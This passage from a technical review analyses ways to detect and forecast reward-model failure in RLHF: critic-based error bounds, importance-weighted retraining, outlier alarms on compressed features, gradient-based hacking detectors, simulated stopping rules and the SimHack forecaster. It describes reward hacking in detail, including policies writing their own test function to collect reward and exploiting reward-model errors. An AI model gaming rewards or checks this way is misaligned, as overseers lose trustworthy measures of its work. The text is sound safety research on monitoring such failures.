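If f gives the true labels, then disagreement with f is error, so

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, f).

This is exact, but Δ(h, f) is unknown without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic h′ they find has a discrepancy at least as large as that of the true labels. With n_S source examples and n_T target examples held out from the critic's training, the following bound then holds with probability 1 − δ:

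target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)],

where the source error and Δ are measured on the held-out examples.

Suppose a reward model misorders 25% of labeled pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of labeled pairs and 20% of policy pairs. The discrepancy is 0.18. With 5,000 held-out pairs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.05. The error on policy pairs is then at most 0.48, a bound barely below the 0.50 error rate of random guessing.

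The HΔH-divergence takes far more data to estimate, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models in a class. Here one model is fixed and the critic is chosen before the held-out examples are used, so a few thousand of them are enough.

The restriction to simple critics matters even more. The second reward model in the earlier best-of-2 example, which reversed the proxy's order only for top-half pairs, would make an excellent critic, with a discrepancy of 0.31. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics built on the features or class scores of the model in use, and these usually could not represent such a reversal.

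The assumption replaces λ. It is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, so nobody can verify it in general without target labels. It fails for the alternating points described earlier, where no threshold model has a discrepancy above 0.001 but the true labels have a discrepancy of 1. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that such cases are unrealistic because nobody chooses real labels to defeat a particular classifier. If every simple labeling that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true labeling is very complicated.

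The bound was tested on 11 image datasets with several kinds of shift. The table shows results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods. Coverage is the share of predictions for which the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence, an earlier estimate | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
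| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic on class scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

The earlier estimate was closest on average but was too optimistic for 70% of the shifts. The bound was hardly ever too optimistic, but it often predicted far more error than there was. An alarm based on the bound would therefore miss few failures but raise many false alarms.

Coverage fell to 75% for critics that used class scores when the model had learned features that make source and target inputs hard to tell apart. A classifier that labels an input "target" whenever h and the critic disagree has accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 on equal numbers of source and target samples. When the features are hard to tell apart, this classifier can't do much better than chance, so Δ must be small whatever the true error. The same problem would affect the domain-invariant reward models described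 earlier, because their training makes source and target responses look alike.

### The choice of loss

Gradient-based training can't maximize disagreement directly, because a count of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the usual substitutes can produce a critic whose discrepancy is too small, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. The supposed upper bound on error may then be lower than the true error.

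The problem arises for inputs that occur in both distributions. Suppose an input is *a* times as probable under the source as under the target. The critic should disagree with the model there whenever *a* is below 1, because disagreeing adds more disagreement on the target than it removes agreement on the source. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss with *K* classes encourages disagreement only when *a* is below *K*/(2*K* − 2). With ten classes, that threshold is 0.56, so at *a* = 0.8 the critic keeps the original label when it should change it.

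Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the original label. It penalizes agreement without specifying which other label the critic should choose. When they repeated the image experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. It also made the error bounds more reliable, but for small δ the bounds from both losses still failed more often than δ allows. A better loss improves the critic but can't ensure that the true labeling function is simple enough for the critic to match.

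### Applying the bound to a reward model

A reward model that chooses between two responses has only two classes, so K = 2 and K/(2K − 2) equals 1. Marchant and colleagues show that the older losses are equivalent to theirs in this case. The correction would matter for a judge that picks the best of three or more responses.

With two classes, training a critic is much like training another reward model. The developer uses the current reward model to pick a winner in each labeled pair and each policy pair, then trains the critic with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to match those choices on the labeled pairs and make the opposite choices on the policy pairs. The developer needs the original human choices only to calculate the source error.

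The critic must use the reward model's internal features. In the image experiments, critics that used class scores gave tighter bounds than critics that used the full features, but a reward model produces only one score per response. A linear function of that score either preserves every ordering or reverses every ordering, so its discrepancy is always zero and the bound would always stay at the source error. With critics on the full features, the image bounds were 28 points too high on average. If the bound were equally loose here, a reward model that was right on 70% of policy pairs would get an error bound of 58%, which is worse than chance.

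A linear critic on features has an advantage over a text classifier because it scores each response separately, so any feature with the same value in both responses cancels. A greeting that opens every policy response would maximize the proxy A-distance but might not help the critic.

The argument for the assumption is much weaker for RLHF than for images. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on the target distribution not being chosen to make the model fail. Training a policy comes close to choosing such a distribution, because it searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates. Marchant and colleagues came closest to testing this when they altered up to half of the target images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. In every case where they altered half the images, their loss found the largest discrepancy of the three losses they compared,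 but they acknowledge that the assumption behind the bound may not hold under such attacks.

Dai and colleagues describe how Coste and colleagues (2023) train an ensemble of reward models and use disagreement among them to optimize the policy cautiously. One method lowers the reward when the models' scores vary widely, and another uses the lowest score in the ensemble.

If two reward models choose different winners for 20% of policy pairs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error is at least 10%. Ensemble disagreement therefore gives a lower limit on average error, whereas a critic gives an upper limit if the assumption holds. An ensemble misses errors that its members share, as does Bai and colleagues' check with a second reward model. Dai and colleagues warn that such errors may occur on unfamiliar responses.

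A critic can expose some errors that an ensemble misses. Suppose the longer response was also the more accurate one in every labeled pair, and every member of an ensemble learned to reward length. The members would agree about a long, inaccurate response. A critic that rewards accuracy would fit the labeled pairs equally well but disagree with the ensemble on the policy's outputs, which would show that the labels don't determine whether to reward length or accuracy. If labelers had preferred long, inaccurate responses, however, the critic would have to fit that preference too, and neither method would detect a problem.

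### Retraining with importance weights

Both methods can warn that a reward model may be unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues try to repair the model with the labels already available. They argue that, with unlimited data, distribution shift harms only a misspecified reward model, meaning one that can't represent people's true preferences. A model that could represent them would learn them from any labeled distribution that covers all responses, so it would also be accurate on the policy's responses.

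Suppose people prefer summaries of about 60 words, but the reward model can only give a fixed bonus or penalty per word. If the labeled summaries have 20 to 50 words, the best fit is a bonus. A policy trained to maximize this reward will soon write 100-word summaries, for which the best fit would be a penalty. More labels for short summaries would only confirm the bonus. With limited data, even a model that could represent the preference for 60 words might get long summaries wrong, because its training data would contain too few of them.

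The importance weight of a labeled pair is the product of its two responses' probability ratios, where each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Averaging the weighted loss over the labeled pairs estimates the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy with PPO in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, they retrained the reward model on the reweighted comparisons, moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, and reset the value function, which PPO uses to predict reward. On Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a gold model as the judge, the win rate against the dataset's reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with three stages. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7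 and 1.7 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

A further set of single runs separated the parts of the method.

| Training method | Gold win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, without changing the reward model. The move lets the policy change more, which suggests the original penalty was stopping it too early. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. That leaves 4.2 points for retraining the reward model. If these runs vary as much as the earlier ones, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the evidence for this part of the gain is weak.

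Even if retraining helped, the importance weights may not have been the reason. True weights vary enormously for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each one at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A labeled pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the new policy has a true weight of practically zero but a flattened weight of about 0.90, and no flattened weight can exceed 1.0023. The second reward model therefore trained on almost the same objective as the first.

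They also tried larger exponents in two-stage runs without the cap, where ordinary PPO reached 64.4%.

| Exponent | Weight of the pair in the example | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 72.2% |

Every exponent tested beat PPO, but making the weights more unequal did not consistently help. The comparison omits an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model without weights. Retraining alone could help, because a policy learns to exploit the particular mistakes of one reward model, and a newly trained model may not make all of them, even with the same data. Without this control, the language experiments provide little evidence that the probability ratios matter.

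The best evidence for the ratios comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, where Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. As the policy moved, the first reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and true reward improved and then declined. The reweighted model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward within three stages. The conditions favored importance weighting because the reward model was clearly misspecified and the labeled actions covered the region the policy moved into.

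A lab could in principle use the same weights to forecast accuracy directly. It would weight held-out labeled pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them, then calculate the reward model's weighted accuracy. This would need no new labels if the labeled responses came from the reference policy and people's preferences stayed the same. But when the weights are very unequal, a few pairs determine the result. A sample of n pairs then gives only about as much precision as n/(1 + χ²)² equally weighted pairs, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence for single responses.

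If 10,000 labeled pairs were reweighted to estimate accuracy on best-of-16 outputs, the effective sample size would be about 147 pairs, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points. For best-of-100, which is only 3.6 nats from the reference policy, the effective sample size would be about four. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 would make the estimate more stable, but with an exponent of 0.001 it would barely differ from the unweighted accuracy on the labeled pairs.

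## Studies that tested an alarm or a forecast

An estimate of a reward model's accuracy helps a developer only if it leads to a timely decision, such as ending a run or paying for new labels. A detector checks the policy's responses for signs that failure is under way. A forecast predicts when failure will happen. At step 100, for example, it might predict that gold reward will peak at step 350. If a detector catches failure late, the developer can return to a saved checkpoint but loses the computation done after it. Only a forecast helps the developer plan how long to train or when to book labelers.

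Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that do. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the start of the failure, so it is negative for an alarm that comes late.

### Outliers in compressed features

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built an alarm into the reward model itself. Their reward model converts each response into a short vector, and a small network calculates the score from that vector. Training penalizes any information in the vector that doesn't help to predict people's choices, an approach called the information bottleneck. Each number in the vector is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean m and variance v depend on the response. The penalty for that number is the distribution's KL divergence from a standard normal:

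½(m² + v − 1 − log v).

If m is always 0 and v is always 1, the number is pure noise and the penalty is zero. If m = 2 and v = 0.1, the number carries a lot of information about the response and the penalty is 2.7 nats. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight, such as 0.1, and adds it to the Bradley-Terry loss. At that weight, keeping the number reduces the total loss only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than 0.27 per response.

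This compression removes details that don't predict the labels, but it can leave biases in place. If labelers usually chose the longer answer, length would help predict their choices, so the compression could keep it.

The 2024 paper measured how far the policy's vectors had separated from the reference policy's. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, then defined an alarm with a statistical cutoff:

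1. Run responses from the reference policy and the current policy through the reward model, and keep their vectors.
2. Fit a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the reference vectors. For each policy response, with vector s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). A deviation counts for more in directions where reference responses rarely vary.
3. Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that a reference response would be at least as far from the mean. If the reference vectors are normal and have k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.
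4. Report the share of policy responses with a p-value below 0.01.

In 128 dimensions, a typical reference response is 11.3 units from the mean, and the cutoff is 13.0. A policy identical to the reference policy would have an outlier share of 1%.

The outlier share is much less sensitive than a classifier's accuracy to a shift in all responses. If training moved every response by three standard deviations in one direction, a classifier could tell the policy's responses from the reference policy's with 93% accuracy, but the outlier share would rise only from 1% to about 4%. The shift would have to be about 6.3 standard deviations to make half of the responses outliers. The alarm therefore goes off mainly for extreme responses and not for moderate drift. That could reduce false alarms, but the alarm could also miss a failure in which every response gets slightly worse.

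The 1% baseline depends on the reference vectors being normally distributed. To bring them closer to normal, Miao and colleagues discard reference responses that are too far from the mean. They also transform the vectors, which makes hacked responses stand out more. A simpler safeguard would be to set aside some reference responses and put the cutoff at the distance that 1% of them exceed.

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using this distance. Their argument assumes that the reward is a linear function of the vector, θᵀs. The labeled comparisons determine θ more precisely in directions where the labeled responses vary more. If the uncertainty about θ has size B, the true reward could be lower than the estimate by up to √B × √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s), which is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance when the mean is zero.

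This argument holds only if Σ describes the labeled responses. Miao and colleagues assume that the reference policy produced those responses. In their main experiments, however, the labeled pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, while the reference policies were trained on ShareGPT conversations. The alarm's reading, like KL divergence from the reference policy, could therefore rise even as the policy moved closer to the labeled responses.

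### Tests on four models

For the 2025 tests, Miao and colleagues used PPO to optimize Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled each model's responses to prompts from 15 datasets and used GPT-4 to identify which responses showed reward hacking. For every model and dataset, the hacked responses were much further from the reference responses than the normal ones were.

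The four models and 15 datasets make 60 combinations, but far fewer independent failures, because the main policies were trained only on prompts from the two Anthropic datasets. The other datasets only supplied new prompts for testing the same policies. Miao and colleagues plotted the outlier share during training on all 15 datasets for Llama 2, but on only three datasets for the other models.

The choice of features and distance measure mattered. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features didn't reliably indicate hacking. Even with the compressed features, straight-line distance and cosine distance didn't clearly separate hacked responses from others in a test on Llama 2. A lab therefore can't assume the alarm will work on its existing reward model, although it could train one with compressed features just for monitoring.

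Miao and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance as a training penalty, which kept the outlier share low. Because the policy was optimized to keep that share low, a low share is weak evidence of quality. GPT-4 win rates also stayed stable, which is better evidence.

### Whether the alarm comes early

The outlier share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues say that this rise coincides with the appearance of outliers, which is true by definition because the alarm counts outliers. It is more useful to compare the rise with response quality, since the win rates GPT-4 gave policies trained against an ordinary reward model also fell markedly late in training. The paper's discussion doesn't establish whether the outlier share rose before the win rates fell, so the alarm's lead time is unknown.

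An alarm of this kind could still go off before average quality falls. Suppose training has improved 95% of responses by 0.1 points each and made the other 5% worse by a full point each. Average quality is still 0.045 points higher than at the start, but if the damaged responses are all outliers, the outlier share has already risen from 1% to about 6%. If every response declined together, the alarm would not give this early warning.

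Miao and colleagues tested the alarm's timing indirectly by using it to stop training of a Llama 2 policy early. On two datasets, the stopped policy's win rate was well above that of a policy trained to the end, and above that of a policy trained with a KL penalty. The alarm therefore went off early enough to be useful, but the published comparison doesn't include stopping at a fixed step, which might have worked as well.

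GPT-4's labels limit what these tests can establish. The labeling prompt covers severe repetition, overcautious refusals, and answers that stray far from the question. These faults are easy to see and change the text a lot, so many distance measures might detect them. A fluent answer with invented facts, like those in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, would count as normal. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so the labels and win rates may share its errors. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that the hacking labels agree with human judgment.

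Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) labeled responses more objectively in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They put the correct answers to math problems in the prompts as hints, disguised as problem ID numbers. A response counted as hacking if the model answered correctly with the real hint but incorrectly with a false one. Their detector computes how training on each response would change parts of the model, groups the responses into two clusters based on these changes, and has a judge model inspect 16 responses from each.

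This detector worked from the earliest checkpoints tested, well before hacking dominated at around step 20. It became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, but a developer would have little need for an alarm by then. These experiments used automatic answer checks instead of a learned reward model, but they support the idea that a detector can find hacked responses while they are still uncommon.

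### Stopping rules in simulated jobs

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported precision, recall and false alarm rates, but only for simulated jobs, without training any language models. Each simulation had 200 fine-tuning jobs sharing 64 GPUs, and formulas generated the training curves. About 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of those, an evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from random noise.

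| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score falls twice in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Job is 65% complete | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss did poorly because of how the simulation was designed. The loss levelled off between 50% and 70% of the way through both failing and healthy jobs, so its plateau was almost useless for telling them apart. Real loss curves might be more or less informative.

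The evaluation rule detects failure after it has begun. The simulator evaluated RLHF jobs at intervals of 15% of the planned run, so a job that peaked at 60% would have its first fall at 75% and its second at 90%. Stopping these jobs saved 9.9% of the planned computation. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to 0.7%.

More frequent evaluation is expensive when people provide the scores. With random noise of 0.01 in each score, precision and recall were both 100%. With noise of 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. If the score were a human win rate, noise of 0.05 would correspond to about 100 comparisons per evaluation, and noise of 0.01 to about 2,500.

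The healthy jobs were also unusually easy to recognize because their scores kept rising rather than levelling off as gold reward did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. If true quality is constant and the noise at each evaluation is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 52%. The rule would therefore stop many runs that had only reached a plateau, although stopping there would do little harm.

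Precision also depends on what share of runs fail. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of failing RLHF jobs to 20%, the evaluation rule's precision fell to 89.1%. If one run in 50 failed, the recall and false alarm rate in the table would give a precision of about 57%. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of the rule on real training records.

### Forecasting onset before training

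In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast reward hacking before a training run began. Most of their experiments used 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but the model could write that function itself. A program gave each solution 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. They tried to predict the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited the loophole.

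A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could take longer to reach the 50% threshold, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. The onset depended heavily on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

SimHack is a small simulator of this process. For every problem, it stores the probabilities that the policy's response will be correct, a hack or neither. It estimates the starting values by sampling the untrained policy, then repeats these steps:

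1. Select the next problems in the planned training order, and draw responses at random from their current probabilities.
2. Compare the reward for each response with the average for its problem, and divide the difference by the standard deviation.
3. Use these values to update the probabilities for all problems. In simplified form, the new probabilities are proportional to α × the old ones + β, where α and β depend on the sampled responses.

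The simulator learns from real training runs how α and β depend on the samples, so a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset times.

The reward comparison helps explain why rare hacks can spread. Suppose that 16 programs for a difficult problem all compile, but only one exploits the loophole and receives the extra 3 points. Its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If half of the programs had earned the extra points, each of their rewards would be only one standard deviation above the average. A hack is therefore reinforced much more strongly on problems that the policy can't solve. Sampling more responses also makes a rare hack more likely to appear. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, 16 samples contain at least one about 1.6% of the time, and 64 samples about 6.2% of the time.

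Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs but used far fewer in their main forecasting test. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one group of settings, then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight different groups of settings. They compared each forecast with ten real runs. The average relative error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85.

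For comparison, using five real runs with each group of settings to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. This error is larger than SimHack's 11.3% because of chance differences between the two small sets of runs. Even a perfect forecast of the true median would have some error when compared with only five runs, so 11.3% may be close to the best possible.

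Some details weaken this result. Both methods had zero error on the settings with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached the threshold, so every onset took the maximum value. Without those settings, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. The rank correlation is based on only eight groups of settings, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.37 to 0.97. The comparison also omits simple forecasts, such as predicting the same onset for all settings.

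A cautious developer would care most about unusually early onsets. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which 20% of runs would reach the threshold, and penalized late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. The simulator's loss on this measure was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% for five real runs.

The forecasts were still useful for planning. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four training orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real runs with these orders, hacking began, on average, 96.6% later than with four ordinary training orders.

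The accuracy figures don't carry over to learned reward models. In these experiments, a program could identify every hack, and the researchers knew about the loophole in advance. A learned reward model may have many errors that nobody has described, and it may overrate a response only slightly. To fit a similar simulator, a lab would need gold scores or human judgments for responses throughout its reference runs, and a way to group responses by the errors they exploit.

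The general method could also apply to reward model failure. A lab could learn how errors spread in low-compute runs of a small model, then forecast a distribution of outcomes for a larger one. SimHack's results also suggest that a distance measured before training can't be enough to predict when a policy will fail, because the same starting policy can fail early or late depending on the training settings.

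### A check on the initial policy

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicted which failures optimization would make more common, but not when. It studied robots trained against reward models that score video. When told to open the middle drawer, the robot sometimes opened the upper one, even before this training. The reward model gave these mistakes an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Under the exponential formula described earlier, light optimization makes any group of outcomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. As predicted, training raised the share of wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 25%. Correct attempts also increased.

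The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The check requires outcome labels for 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, and somebody has to think of the failure in advance. KL divergence from the initial policy would not have been a substitute, because it was about the same for policies that made the mistake more often as for policies that did not.

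### A direct test of distance

None of these studies measured an H-divergence or ran a classifier two-sample test. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that evaluated either one against overoptimization curves. Researchers could do this evaluation with existing methods and a gold reward model.

Researchers would first have to define failure. They could count a run as failed when its gold reward drops at least 0.2 standard deviations below its earlier maximum and stays there. By that definition, the runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which ended at most 0.10 below their peaks, would be healthy. For runs that fail, the researchers would forecast the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks. They could score ranking accuracy as a separate target.

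The runs should vary in ways that separate distance from training progress. For example, the researchers could train proxies on 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 comparisons, with the labeled responses written by the reference policy in half of the cases and by different models in the other half. Using PPO with and without a KL penalty, and repeating each combination ten times, would take 160 runs. SimHack's runs averaged about 28 GPU-hours each, so these would take roughly 4,400 GPU-hours, excluding gold scoring. Best-of-N would provide another optimizer without further policy training.

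Varying the amount of data is especially informative with best-of-N. KL divergence and total variation from the reference policy depend only on N, so they can't predict which of the four proxies will fail first. The disagreement discrepancy or a distance measured on each proxy's internal features might predict this, because both depend on what the reward model has learned.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would calculate every measure from the same samples and compare the results with these baselines:

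- the number of training steps
- the average proxy reward
- the KL divergence from the reference policy
- a constant forecast equal to the median peak in earlier runs
- a fitted gold-reward curve like Gao and colleagues'

The researchers should report how many gold scores the fitted curve uses, since the distance measures use none.

Researchers should choose each alarm's threshold on one set of runs and test it, unchanged, on runs with a data size or optimizer that the first set didn't include. Randomly dividing checkpoints between the two sets would make the test too easy, because neighboring checkpoints from the same run are very similar. Forecasts should come at a fixed early point, such as a quarter of the way through the planned training, so that no method gains an advantage by forecasting later.

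Lead time alone is a poor score, since an alarm that always goes off at the start has the longest lead. A better measure is how much of the available gold reward the developer keeps by stopping at the alarm. In an invented example, three runs peak at steps 200, 400 and 800, and each run's gain in gold reward follows a symmetric quadratic curve that returns to zero at twice the peak step.

| Stopping rule | Average lead time | Average share of the maximum gain |
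|---|---|---|
| At 10% of the peak step | 420 steps | 19% |
| At 80% of the peak step | 93 steps | 96% |
| At 120% of the peak step | −93 steps | 96% |
| At step 267 in every run | 200 steps | 78% |

Step 267 is the best fixed stopping point for these runs. A distance alarm would have to keep more than 78% of the gain to be worth using. The alarm that goes off 20% late does as well as the one 20% early, although a developer worried about harmful responses might prefer the early one.

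The test should also include harmless changes, such as a new opening phrase that leaves gold reward unchanged, to see which measures raise false alarms. Estimating the false alarm rate well would require many healthy runs, because an alarm that did not go off in any of 30 such runs could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 10%.

Finally, people should judge a few of the checkpoints, in case the gold model makes the same errors as the proxy. They could compare the checkpoint chosen by an alarm with the one at the best fixed step, which would take the 783 judgments calculated earlier if they preferred one of them 55% of the time. This would test the alarm's practical value without people having to locate the peak.
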